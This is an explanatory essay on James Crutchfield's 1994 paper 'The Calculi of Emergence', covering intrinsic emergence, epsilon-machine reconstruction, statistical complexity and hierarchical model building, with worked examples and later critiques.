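# James Crutchfield's "The Calculi of Emergence" (1994): intrinsic emergence and hierarchical machine reconstruction

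## Deciding which kind of emergence is being claimed

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many interacting parts, of structure that the rules for the parts do not directly describe. Birds in a flock turn together although none of them leads, and vortices form in water although the equations of fluid motion describe only the balance of forces from point to point. Scientists use the word for very different cases, often without saying what has appeared or for whom it is new. *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), by the physicist James Crutchfield, sorts these cases and proposes a test for one of them. Crutchfield presented the work at a seminar on complex systems in Numazu, Japan, in April 1993 and published it in *Physica D* (volume 75, pages 11 to 54). The Santa Fe Institute's press has since included it in a collection of foundational papers on complexity, with an introduction by Sloot,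 Quax and Gu titled *Natural Information Processing*.

In 1987 Crutchfield and a colleague published a method for working out a system's equations of motion from a series of measurements. As Crutchfield (2017) recalled in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, the method worked well when the researcher happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system. With an unsuitable form, it failed badly and gave no clue to a better one. In the 1994 paper, Crutchfield generalizes the problem by asking how people can discover something their existing language cannot express if they can describe discoveries only in that language. He meant the question to apply to an organism trying to predict its surroundings as much as to a physicist in a laboratory.

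### Three notions of emergence

In the loosest sense, emergence means that something new appears, a feature that neither the equations of motion nor the starting and boundary conditions specify directly. Crutchfield considers this definition nearly empty, because almost any system that changes over time will have such features. A useful definition has to say what the "something" is and in what respect it is new.

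Crutchfield calls it pattern formation when an outside observer identifies organization in a system. One example is deterministic chaos, in which exact rules produce behavior that looks random. Each state has exactly one successor, but the observer eventually cannot measure accurately enough or calculate enough to predict what comes next. In another example, random motion produces order. A particle moves about a plane in random steps, never stepping straight back, and its path becomes a fractal, in which small stretches statistically resemble large ones. (Crutchfield calls this a self-avoiding random walk, a name mathematicians usually keep for paths that never revisit any point.) In both examples, the novelty exists only for the observer. The chaotic system's unpredictability does not affect how it moves from one state to the next, and the fractal shape of the particle's path does not affect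 its next step.

Much of what physicists call self-organization falls under the same heading, including the rolls that form in a heated fluid and the spiral waves in some chemical reactions. Scientists at first denied that there were patterns in the best known of those reactions, the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, and Crutchfield notes that the experiments behaved the same way after opinion changed. He compares the observer to a receiver at the end of a communication channel who already has the codebook. The receiver can decode whatever the codebook covers, and everything else looks like noise. Physicists do sometimes extend the codebook, for example by finding the quantity that characterizes a new state of matter. But they do so through inventive guesswork that they verify afterwards, and the procedure doesn't explain how they arrive at the guess.

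Emergence is intrinsic when the system itself uses the pattern. Crutchfield's example is a capital market. Traders and firms, each following its own strategy, collectively produce prices. In an efficient market those prices reflect all the available information, and the same traders and firms use them to decide what to make, buy and hold. Without the prices they would act differently, even if no economist ever studied the market, whereas the random walk would be the same if nobody had ever thought of fractals. The market is only an illustration, since Crutchfield takes its efficiency from the finance literature and does not model a market.

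Not all later writers have kept this meaning. *Steps of the meta-structures project to model general processes of emergence (1)* (2009) credits Crutchfield with the concept but quotes a definition of intrinsic emergence as unpredictable behavior that changes a system so deeply that it needs a new model. That definition omits the requirement that the system use the pattern.

### An observer inside the system

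Saying that a system uses a pattern implies that the system contains an observer. Crutchfield illustrated this with an imagined world of agents, in which each agent's environment consists of all the other agents. Each agent senses only part of the environment's current state. From a series of these readings, it builds a model that predicts later readings as well as its memory and computing power allow. It then acts on the model, which changes the environment the other agents are trying to predict. The world as a whole may follow deterministic rules and still look partly random to every agent, because their senses and computing power are so limited. An agent that captures more of the regularities around it can exploit more of them, and presumably survives better.

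Crutchfield uses "model" broadly. He is willing to infer a model from an agent's behavior, for instance from the fact that its responses vary with its environment, or that it retains some memory of the past and makes decisions. The agent need not contain a map or a set of equations that an outsider could point to, and the designer of such a world, he says, may have to "excavate" the model. This broad sense covers ants as well as economists. It also means that somebody outside the agent identifies the model, which is a problem for the argument Crutchfield goes on to build.

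### The regress argument and the operational definition

Crutchfield argues that intrinsic emergence is the only well-defined kind. Suppose emergence always consists of an observer detecting a pattern. The observer is also a natural system, so its detection is another pattern, which needs a second observer to detect it, and so on without end. The definition is therefore never complete. Crutchfield avoids this regress by treating the observer as part of the process. A pattern then counts as new relative to other structures in the same process, which respond to it.

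Crutchfield restates the idea as an operational definition. A process undergoes emergence if, at some time, the organization of its information processing changes so that a distinct and more powerful level of intrinsic computation appears that was absent under earlier conditions. Applying the definition therefore requires comparing the same process before and after the change. Intrinsic computation is how a process stores, transmits and transforms information, whether or not anyone finds the result useful. A turbulent fluid that retains traces of its past does only intrinsic computation, whereas a pocket calculator also does useful computation, because a person reads off the answer. "More powerful" refers to the ranking of abstract machines in computer science. For example, a machine with an unlimited stack of memory can recognize patterns that no machine with a fixed amount of memory can.

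The two formulations do not quite match. Intrinsic emergence requires that the system use the pattern, while the operational definition requires only that its computing power increase, and Crutchfield deliberately defined intrinsic computation without reference to usefulness. The link between them is a hypothesis, stated early in the paper, that intrinsic emergence increases computational capability, which the system can then use. This may well hold for markets and ant colonies, but a process could also gain a kind of memory that no part of it ever used and still satisfy the operational definition.

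### Whether the outside observer can be removed

A definition can avoid the regress by naming its observer and stopping there, as Bonabeau and Dessalles do in *Detection and emergence* (1997). They treat an observer as a hierarchy of detectors, devices that give a yes-or-no response, and hold that emergence occurs when a higher detector switches on and simplifies the observer's whole description of the system. For example, a listener who recognizes a word can drop the separate speech sounds from the description. However, they conclude that emergence depends wholly on the observer and that nothing would emerge without human observers and their concepts. This is hard to reconcile with an ant colony, whose members depended on its division of labor long before any human described it. Bonabeau and Dessalles could answer that this dependence is real and that people add only the label "emergent",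 but Crutchfield meant the label to describe that dependence.

*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) takes a middle position. It accepts that emergence depends on an observer, but identifies systems in which the emergent information grows without limit, so that every formal theory an observer might devise eventually fails to predict them. Emergence in these systems is in a sense independent of observers, but only in the limit, and again the system need not use what emerges.

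A more serious difficulty for Crutchfield is that someone outside the system must still identify the inner observer. A person studying an ant colony decides where the observing part begins and ends, what counts as a response, and what model the responses imply. The computation they find also depends on the instrument, the rule that turns the system's hidden state into the symbols an observer sees. In one of Crutchfield's examples, a process with two hidden states needs a model with one state if the observer sees the hidden states directly, but infinitely many if the observer sees them through a distorting instrument. Someone who changed instruments halfway through could therefore report a leap in computing power when the process had not changed. Crutchfield concedes in his abstract that detecting emergence is "inherently subjective", which seems hard to reconcile with his later statement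 that intrinsic emergence is a nonsubjective notion.

The best reply comes from a dispute in thermodynamics over whether quantities such as entropy are properties of a gas or summaries of an observer's ignorance. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, answer that each side is right about a different step in describing a system. An observer first chooses what to measure, based on interests and equipment, and the measurements sort the system's microscopic states into groups. Sometimes these groups are too coarse for prediction. A magnet's response to a field, for example, can depend on the fields applied to it earlier, so the observer has to record those fields or measure the magnetization as well. The observer can also merge groups that have the same consequences when the grouping is finer than necessary. The procedure ends at what Crutchfield calls causal states, sets of past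 sequences that all give the same probabilities for the future. For a given choice of measurements, the system's dynamics determine a single end point, regardless of what the observer believes.

So two observers with the same instrument and enough data should reach the same answer. The reply gives no reason to prefer one instrument to another, but Crutchfield's imagined world suggests that the agent's own senses are the instrument that matters. An outsider may misidentify those senses, but that would be an ordinary factual mistake, like an anatomist misidentifying an organ. The regress argument therefore does not prove that intrinsic emergence is the only coherent notion. The distinction it was meant to support is easier to defend, because whether some part of a system responds to a pattern is a matter of fact, even when people need instruments to find out.

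Shalizi and Moore also offer a definition of emergence that requires no observer inside the system. A coarse description emerges from a finer one if it has a higher predictive efficiency, meaning that a larger share of its information bears on its own future. Their example is a cubic centimeter of argon. Specifying its internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 bear on the future when the time step is a millisecond, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the full molecular state takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and the efficiency is only 0.5 even with a time step of a nanosecond. In this sense, thermodynamics emerges from molecular motion. But nothing in the argon uses the coarse description, so the definition makes the idea of pattern formation more rigorous without clarifying intrinsic emergence.

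Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Software in the natural world*. They call a large-scale process emergent when it is self-contained in the way software is. For example, if a program sets c equal to a + b, the value of c depends on the transistors only through a and b. They distinguish three conditions.

- Informational closure holds when the full small-scale history predicts the large-scale future no better than the large-scale history does by itself.
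- Causal closure holds when every small-scale distinction that affects the large-scale future is also visible at the large scale, so that interventions there give all the control there is.
- Computational closure holds when merging states in the smallest predictive model of the small-scale process yields the corresponding model of the large-scale one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that the informational and causal conditions are equivalent. When the large-scale variable depends only on the system's present state, these conditions also guarantee computational closure, but computational closure does not guarantee them.

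One of their cases is the Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory whose connections store a set of patterns. They track how closely the current activity matches each stored pattern, rather than following each neuron. These few scores determine the probabilities for every neuron's next state, and hence for the next scores. A large-scale pattern therefore influences what the parts do, much as prices do in a market. In another case, a walker wanders at random through a network of tightly knit communities. The sequence of communities it visits is also self-contained, but no part of the system is affected by it, so self-containment alone does not guarantee that a large-scale pattern influences the parts.

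Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. Pure noise passes the informational and causal tests, and only the computational analysis shows that it is trivial. The causal interpretation holds only if the investigator observes the small-scale system in full, and the necessary models are hard to estimate for large systems. The tests also have a different aim from Crutchfield's operational definition, since closure relates two levels of description of the same process, while his definition compares an earlier condition with a later one. A system that had a self-contained large-scale level from the start would meet Rosas and colleagues' criteria without having undergone emergence in Crutchfield's sense.

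Crutchfield never simulated his world of agents. He acknowledged that he had not treated modeling, computation and the invention of new model classes in the "fully dynamic setting" that this world required, and he left that to a future study he named evolutionary mechanics. His worked examples concern the onset of chaos, hidden processes seen through an instrument, and cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule). In each, a scientist outside the system infers the structure, so the paper defines intrinsic emergence but gives no example of it.

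A reader who meets a claim of emergence can put these questions to it:

- What has appeared, and which earlier description of the system left it out?
- Who detected it, with what instrument and what class of models, and would another reasonable choice show it too?
- Did the system itself acquire a kind of computation that it lacked before, or did someone only begin to measure it differently?
- Which part of the system responds to the pattern, and how would that part behave if the pattern were absent?
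- Does the large-scale description predict its own future as well as a full small-scale description would?

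## Building the smallest predictive model within one class

To say that a process has gained computing power, an observer needs a ranking of kinds of computation and a way to tell from measurements which kind the process performs. Crutchfield took the ranking from computer science. To identify the kind of computation, he used a method that he and Karl Young had introduced in 1989 for finding the smallest model that predicts as well as the data allow.

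### Machines ranked by their memory

In the theory of computation, a string is a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all binary strings with no two adjacent 0s. Theorists ask what sort of machine can read any string and decide whether it belongs to a given language, and they rank machines by the memory they have.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. This is enough to check the rule against two 0s in a row, which only requires remembering whether the last symbol was a 0. Checking that a string consists of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s requires more memory, since the count may exceed any fixed number of states. A stack automaton can do this because it also has an unlimited pile of items, although it can reach only the top one. It adds an item for every 0 and removes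 one for every 1. A Turing machine, at the top of the ranking, can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape.

The ranking is only a partial order, because two classes can each do something that the other cannot. A machine with two counters, reading one symbol per step, can check that a run of 0s, a run of 1s and a run of 2s all have the same length. A machine with a single stack cannot do this, but it can check that the part of a string after a marker mirrors the part before it, which no fixed number of counters can do at one symbol per step. An observer who needs a more powerful class may therefore have several to choose from. For the same reason, Crutchfield rejected a single score combining a process's level in the hierarchy with its complexity at that level.

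Crutchfield also lists what a natural scientist would find missing from this theory. It largely leaves out probability, although real measurements nearly always contain randomness. It starts from a known language, whereas a scientist has to infer the structure from data. It seldom deals with systems extended in space or with quantities that vary continuously. Its strings are finite, while physicists often study processes that have run long enough to settle into steady statistics. He works on probability, inference and space, and avoids continuous quantities by using an instrument to turn them into symbols.

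Computer scientists usually study useful computation, in which someone supplies the input and interprets the device's final configuration as the answer. To describe intrinsic computation, an observer instead looks for memory, logical operations, and the creation and transmission of information.

### From measurements to causal states

Reconstruction begins with the series of symbols that the instrument produces. In a recent application, *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), the raw measurements are the waiting times between bursts of radio waves from space. A simpler example is a source that emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that it always emits a 1 after a 0. It is called the golden mean process because the number of permitted strings (2 of length one, then 3, 5, 8 and so on) grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio. Crutchfield used its two-state diagram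 in 1994, but only to show which strings can occur. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the version with these probabilities.

The observer next slides a window along the data and stores every subsequence in a tree, where each path from the root is one subsequence. Each node represents a particular past, and the branches below it show which futures followed and how often. The observer has to choose the tree's depth and how far ahead to compare futures. In his tutorial slides *Practical Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2001) suggests looking ahead by half the tree's depth.

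For the example, a tree of depth four gives these probabilities for the next two symbols:

| Last two symbols | Next two are 11 | Next two are 10 | Next two are 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The observer then merges pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same state if and only if

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

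for every possible future. The first two rows of the table are identical, so the pasts 11 and 01 go into one state, a. The past 10 forms a second state, b.

Finally, the observer finds the transitions by adding a symbol to a past and looking up the state of the longer past. From state a, a 1 leads back to a and a 0 leads to b, each with probability 1/2. From b, the next symbol is always 1, which leads to a. For a given symbol, every past in a group leads to the same next state, because two pasts that give the same probabilities for everything to come still do so after the same symbol has followed both. The states and transitions make up the epsilon-machine. The epsilon indicates that the model is an approximation and depends on the instrument's resolution.

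Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, say that they use the word "causal" in the weakest sense available, in which one kind of event regularly follows another with a definite probability. The reconstruction does not test what would happen if somebody intervened in the process.

### Separate measures of randomness and structure

The finished machine yields two numbers. The entropy rate, h, is the average unpredictability of the next symbol given the whole past:

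h = −Σₛ p(s) Σₓ p(x|s) log₂ p(x|s)

Here p(s) is the share of time the process spends in state s, and p(x|s) is the probability that the next symbol is x in that state. In the example, the process enters b only from a, and does so half the time it is in a, so p(b) is half of p(a). This gives p(a) = 2/3 and p(b) = 1/3. The next symbol carries one bit of information in state a and none in state b, where it is certain, so the entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol. An observer who only counted symbols would find twice as many 1s as 0s and calculate an unpredictability of 0.918 bits per symbol. Remembering one symbol reduces that by about a quarter of a bit.

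The statistical complexity, C, is the information needed to say which causal state the process is in:

C = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

In the example, C is (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585), or about 0.918 bits. Counting symbols gives the same figure, but only because the last symbol in this process identifies the state. With two states, C cannot exceed 1 bit.

A fair coin shows how far apart the two measures can be. Every past gives the same even odds for the next flip, so all pasts belong to one state and C is zero, although h is at its maximum of 1 bit. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) compares the coin with a source that produces only heads, which also has one state, and with one that alternates between heads and tails. The alternating source is perfectly predictable, but only for an observer who remembers the last symbol, which takes one bit.

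| Process | Entropy rate h (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating heads and tails | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| No two 0s in a row | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| Even process (1s only in blocks of even length) | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The last two rows show that two different processes can have the same two numbers. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) finds that these processes differ in a third quantity, the information that the observed past and future share. It is about 0.25 bits for the process without two 0s in a row and 0.918 bits for the even process, equal to its statistical complexity. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this shared information never exceeds the statistical complexity. It can be much smaller, so an observer generally has to build the machine to learn how much memory prediction requires.

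### The contrast with Kolmogorov complexity

An older measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal Turing machine print a given string. A record of 1,000 coin flips almost always needs a program of about 1,000 bits, while 1,000 symbols without two 0s in a row need about 667 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a long string grows at the entropy rate, so it mainly measures randomness.

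Statistical complexity is roughly what remains after subtracting the random bits. Crutchfield pictures a Turing machine connected to a source of randomness, which can simulate coin flips by drawing on that source instead of storing a list of results. He anticipates the objection that a complete physical account should include whatever produces the randomness. He answers that nature has many effective sources of randomness, including chaos, and that most sciences don't need to account for every random bit.

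That is reasonable for someone who wants forecasts, but the two measures can then rank the same string in opposite ways. A short program can print any number of digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low for their length. They also pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, so reconstruction from any practical sample would probably give one state and the highest possible entropy rate, and miss the rule that generates the digits.

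No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that it applies to a single sequence, requires exact reproduction of any noise, and ignores how much time and storage the program uses. Crutchfield considers statistical complexity less subjective as well, because the rule for merging pasts derives the states from the process's behavior, so nobody has to choose a representation. This is true only once the instrument is fixed. In 1994 he had already stressed that information, entropy and complexity all depend on the representation an observer assumes.

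### Proofs of minimality and uniqueness

When Crutchfield wrote the 1994 paper, nobody had published an explicit proof that the epsilon-machine was the smallest optimal predictor. Shalizi and Crutchfield supplied one five years later. They began from the fact that every method of prediction sorts pasts into groups, since it gives the same forecast for all the pasts in a group. They then compared causal states with every other possible grouping and proved four results:

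- No grouping predicts better, because causal states predict as well as the entire past.
- No equally good grouping has a lower statistical complexity.
- Any grouping that matches causal states on both counts is the same grouping, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.
- No equally good grouping has less uncertainty about which state comes next.

If another model groups together pasts from two causal states, its forecast for that group averages two different forecasts, which leaves more uncertainty than keeping them apart. A model that predicts equally well can therefore only subdivide the causal states, and subdividing never reduces the information needed to name the current state.

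These results apply to predicting the future at every length. An observer who cares only about the next few symbols may manage with fewer states, as Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) note in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*. The results also cover only models that group pasts. A mechanism with hidden states that the past does not reveal can be much smaller than the best predictor of its output, as Crutchfield's example of the distorting instrument shows. So the epsilon-machine is the smallest model for predicting a process, but not always the smallest for generating it. The proofs also assume symbols at discrete times, statistics that do not change over time, and exact knowledge of all the probabilities.

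### Choices that finite data force on the analyst

Nobody with real data knows the probabilities exactly. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, therefore start with a single state, as if the data were coin flips, and add states only when a statistical test shows they are needed. They tried this on 10,000 symbols from the even process, using pasts of up to three symbols. The next symbol was a 1 in 50 percent of cases after a 0 but 75 percent after a 1, so the algorithm separated those pasts. A 1 followed 01 in all 1,655 cases, so the algorithm added another state. After discarding two temporary states, it had the correct two-state machine, with estimated probabilities of 0.497 and 0.503 for true values of 0.5.

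The pasts can be too short or too long. If the analyst had used only one symbol of history, the model would have produced odd blocks of 1s, which never occur in the data, and its entropy rate would have been about 0.87 bits instead of 0.67. If the pasts are long, the data soon contain too few examples of each one. There are 8,192 binary strings of length 13, so in 10,000 symbols many of them would appear about once or not at all. *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), which applies the algorithm to brain recordings from fruit flies, gives a guideline under which the usable length grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Computing time also limits the length, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length.

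The analyst must also decide how much two sets of frequencies must differ to count as different futures. Too much tolerance merges pasts that belong apart and makes the process look more random than it is, while too little lets chance fluctuations create states that do not exist. Shalizi and colleagues set the test so that it would wrongly separate two matching pasts about 1 percent of the time. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), such methods are more demanding than fitting a hidden Markov model with a structure the analyst assumed in advance, and Bayesian inference has been the most reliable of them.

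Mistakes with the instrument are harder to notice. Crutchfield records only whether each value of the logistic map, a chaotic equation, lies above or below a dividing line. If the line is in the right place, this record loses no information, because a long enough string of readings determines the starting value to any precision. At the map's most chaotic setting, moving the line produces the distorting instrument from his two-state example, and the model becomes infinite. But if an instrument misses the relevant variable altogether, its readings may look like coin flips. A one-state model will then fit them perfectly, and only a different instrument would reveal the error.

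The best way to check the other choices is to vary them and count the states. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) tested two algorithms on the even process, and both found the right states over a range of history lengths, as long as there was enough data for the length chosen. A count that stays the same over such a range is good evidence that the states belong to the process. If the count keeps rising even with ample data, finite automata may be the wrong class of model.

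## Moving to a new model class when the model keeps growing

When the number of states keeps rising, Crutchfield proposes studying the growing models themselves. An observer who compares a series of increasingly large and accurate automata may find that they grow according to a rule. A machine from a more powerful class can then store the rule instead of the states. Crutchfield calls this change of class "innovation" and the whole procedure "hierarchical reconstruction."

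### The five steps

1. Start with the data, which count as the lowest-level model.
2. Build a model at the next level by grouping states of the lower-level model that lead to the same futures. The groups become the new states.
3. Build more accurate models of the same class.
4. If their size grows without limit, go up a level and return to step 2.
5. If their size settles at a finite value, stop.

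Ordinary reconstruction already includes two such moves. A list of measurements keeps growing while the observer keeps measuring. If the source repeats itself, a tree of its subsequences stays finite, with one path for each point in the cycle. If the source is partly random, the tree grows exponentially with its depth, so the observer groups its nodes into the states of a finite automaton. The automaton stays finite only if the influence of past symbols fades fast enough. Otherwise the observer has to look for a pattern among the automaton's states.

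Nobody can build an unlimited series of models, so Crutchfield also gives a practical rule that an agent should change class when its model nears the largest size it can handle. An agent that never switches will always see some regular part of its environment as random. It may still survive, and he points out that houseflies and humans share the same environment. But when the agent switches depends on its own capacity as well as on the process. A source that repeats every thousand symbols can be modeled by a finite automaton, yet an agent with room for only a hundred states would run out of space and look for a more powerful class.

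### Two definitions of an epsilon-machine

The 1994 paper makes this search part of its full definition of an epsilon-machine, which is the smallest model in the least powerful class that gives a finite description. In his 2017 history, Crutchfield uses the term for the causal states and the transitions between them, which need not be finite in number. This is the usual later meaning, and the proofs that the epsilon-machine is minimal and unique concern this causal-state model. The 1994 paper sometimes refers to infinite epsilon-machines, although its full definition rules them out.

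The choice of definition for the epsilon-machine matters whenever a process has infinitely many causal states but a finite model in a higher class. The epsilon-machine is the infinite model under the later definition and the finite model under the full 1994 definition. The 1994 definition may also not determine a single model, because the ranking of machines is only partial and two classes that are not ranked relative to each other might both give finite descriptions.

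### The logistic map at the onset of chaos

The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 1 − x and by a fixed parameter to get the next number. As the parameter increases, the numbers settle into cycles of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The doublings come closer together until, at a specific parameter value, chaos begins. Crutchfield examined the map at that value, recording each number as a 0 or 1 according to which side of a correctly placed dividing line it fell on.

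Using sequences of up to 16 symbols, he obtained an automaton with 47 states. The number of states was still climbing when he had extended the sequences to 64 symbols. Many of the 47 states formed chains with only one way forward, so he replaced each chain with the string it produced. The remaining states, where the path branched, formed a regular arrangement, and the strings between them followed a simple rule. Two registers, A and B, each hold a string. At every update, A receives two copies of B's old contents, and B receives its own old contents followed by A's:

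A → BB, B → BA

| Updates | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

The strings double in length each time, and the two registers always differ only in their last symbol. A small machine with these registers can therefore replace the growing series of automata. Crutchfield found that the automata also kept growing for the circle map, a simple model of two coupled oscillators, at its onset of chaos with the ratio between the oscillators at the golden mean. The rule A → AB, B → A gave a finite description in that case.

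The registers handle whole strings, but the logistic map produces one symbol at a time, so Crutchfield also gave an equivalent machine that works symbol by symbol, a nested stack automaton. It can open a new stack inside an existing one, but must finish with the inner stack before returning to the outer one. The automaton is much less powerful than a Turing machine, which Stephen Wolfram had proposed as the model for systems between order and chaos.

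In *The Computational Complexity of Symbolic Dynamics at the Onset of Chaos*, Lakdawala proved that a nested stack automaton can recognize the sequences that describe the map's successive cycles. He also proved that a simpler stack automaton, which reads its input once from left to right and does not nest its stacks, cannot recognize them. If it could, the set would have to contain a series of words whose lengths followed a quadratic formula, but the cycles double in length. For maps with two turning points instead of one, he needed a linear bounded automaton, whose memory is proportional to the length of its input and which is more powerful than a nested stack automaton but less powerful than a Turing machine.

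A queue, which returns symbols in the order they entered, can also serve as the memory. In *Queues, Stacks, and Transcendentality at the Transition to Chaos*, Moore and Lakdawala designed a machine with a queue for a larger set of sequences that includes the map's behavior before it settles down. The machine keeps the current cycle in the queue and compares it with the input. If only the last symbol of the cycle fails to match, the machine starts to expand the cycle by replacing each 0 with 11 and each 1 with 10, which is Crutchfield's register rule in another form. One queue or two ordinary stacks can process these sequences at one step per symbol, but a single ordinary stack cannot. Moore and Lakdawala conclude that the map's memory resembles a queue. An observer can describe the same regularity with registers, nested stacks or a queue, and the growth of the automata does not determine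 which to choose.

The physicist Peter Grassberger disputes the figure of 47. In *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"* (2017), he calculates that the smallest automaton for sequences of up to 16 symbols has 16 recurring states, plus 15 that occur only at the start of an observation. Crutchfield replied that Grassberger had confused several reconstruction methods and that newer methods had largely superseded the early work, but he did not address the disputed figure. The growth is not in doubt, and Moore and Lakdawala credit Grassberger with first pointing out that the map needs infinitely many states at the onset of chaos.

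### A hidden process seen through a poor instrument

Crutchfield's example of a distorting instrument is a hidden Markov model with two states, A and B. From either state, it goes to A or B with equal probability. The observer sees a 0 when the process goes from B to A, and a 1 for the other three transitions.

After a 0, the observer knows that the process is in A. The next symbol must be a 1, and it leaves A and B equally likely. Another 1 rules out a move from B to A. Three equally likely moves remain, and only one of them ends in A, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. After n ones since the last 0, the formulas are:

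- probability that the hidden state is A: 1/(n + 1)
- probability that the next symbol is 0: n/(2(n + 1))
- share of time the process spends in this situation: (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺²

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of A | Probability that 0 comes next | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |

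The probability of a 0 is different for every n, so each n is a separate causal state and there are infinitely many of them. The golden mean process allows the same sequences with just two states, so the infinitely many states are needed only to get the probabilities right. Yet a machine with one state and one counter describes the original process completely. It adds one to the counter for every 1, resets it after every 0, and calculates the probabilities from the count.

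*Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (Grassberger, 2017) gives a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits and an entropy rate of about 0.678 bits per symbol. The complexity is finite because long runs of 1s are rare, and the process spends only 0.6 percent of its time in states with n of ten or more. Step 4 is ambiguous because the number of states grows without limit but the statistical complexity does not. An observer who measured a model's size by its statistical complexity would see that size level off and never look for the counter. Crutchfield treats the example as a case of divergence, so he is counting states here.

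Grassberger also uses this process to challenge the claim that causal states sort pasts into separate groups. An observer with no data considers A and B equally likely, as does one who has seen a 0 followed by a single 1. The state for n = 1 therefore covers both a particular history and no history. Crutchfield answers that the definition has several versions, for finite and infinite pasts. With infinite pasts, the overlap disappears because the most recent 0 fixes n, and pasts without a 0 have zero probability.

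### Belief states as points in a simplex

A belief state is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to the hidden states, given the symbols seen so far. With two hidden states, it is a point on a line segment whose ends represent certainty about A and certainty about B. With three hidden states it is a point in a triangle, and with four a point in a tetrahedron. These shapes are all simplexes. Each new symbol changes the probabilities and so moves the point. In the example, the point starts at the A end after a 0, moves toward the B end with each 1 that follows, and jumps back at the next 0.

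The observer in this example visits a countable set of separate points. Crutchfield shows that other hidden Markov models lead to a set of belief states that is fractal or fills a continuous range, even though they have few hidden states. The statistical complexity is then infinite. He compares such processes by the dimension of the set, which is zero for the countable example and not a whole number for the fractal one. He gives no machine as simple as the counter for the fractal and continuous cases, and leaves further results to a later paper. The original hidden Markov model is still a finite description of how the symbols arise, but an observer must track a point in the simplex to make the best predictions.

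### Cellular automata 18 and 54

Crutchfield's third set of examples is patterns in space. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. The resulting picture looks disordered but consists of regions in which every other cell is 0 and the rest are random. Filtering out these regions leaves only the boundaries between them, which wander at random and vanish in pairs when they meet. Predicting this random wandering as well as possible takes no memory, so the description is finite and the search can stop.

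Rule 54 has a repeating background. When Crutchfield's colleague James Hanson filtered it out, several kinds of particle remained, which move and collide in ways that are neither periodic nor random. Crutchfield thought a description in terms of particles might still be infinite. He suggested looking for regularities among the particles, but left the case unresolved.

### How the procedure can go wrong

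An observer cannot prove from a finite record that a model would grow forever. In the hidden Markov example, the probability of a 0 is 0.4545 after ten 1s and 0.4583 after eleven. A record of 10,000 symbols would contain only about 27 runs that reach ten 1s, and an observer would need well over ten million symbols to distinguish the difference from chance variation. With a realistic amount of data, the observer would probably find a handful of states and see no reason to invent a counter.

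The opposite mistake is also possible, because a state count that keeps rising may come from the algorithm and not the process. Crutchfield acknowledges that algorithms that build a model by splitting states, like the one Shalizi and colleagues tried on the even process, often produce more states as the data increase. He blames a step that makes an approximate model deterministic, so that each symbol leads from a given state to only one next state. This step can increase the number of states exponentially. He recommends a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that each machine on a list of candidates produced the data. But comparing the candidates does not show whether the right class is missing from the list.

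Grassberger doubts that an algorithm should move to a simpler model. If an observer knows the statistics of the even process only for sequences of up to eight symbols, the model that assumes nothing further is much larger than the true two-state machine. A person might guess the simple rule, but he thinks an algorithm that returned it without sufficient reason would have failed. He concedes that the case for preferring the simpler structure is hard to dismiss, and that guesses from finite data can be useful if people test them afterwards. The register rule for the logistic map is easy to test because it predicts what longer sequences should look like.

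The instrument can also create the complexity that the observer is trying to explain, as it does in the hidden Markov example. Crutchfield concludes that evolution should strongly favor good senses. Yet his five steps don't include trying another instrument, and an observer with only the symbols might invent a counter that a better measurement would have made unnecessary. In the logistic map at the onset of chaos, by contrast, the dividing line is in the right place and the infinite memory is a property of the map itself.

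Finally, the procedure does not fully explain where the new mechanism comes from. Grouping the states reveals a regularity, but somebody still has to think of registers, a counter or particles to express it. Crutchfield admits that innovation must include what he calls an undetermined component, "albeit small", because nobody has a complete, ordered list of the basic elements of computation. He argues that grouping the states first narrows the search considerably and shows where a random search would be most useful. This is plausible, but he does not measure how much of the work remains. In the logistic example he found the register rule by inspecting a diagram, and in 2017 he still described the automatic construction of theories from raw data as a challenge. Observers can use the procedure to learn that they may need a new language and to get strong hints about it, but they cannot rely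 on it to supply one.

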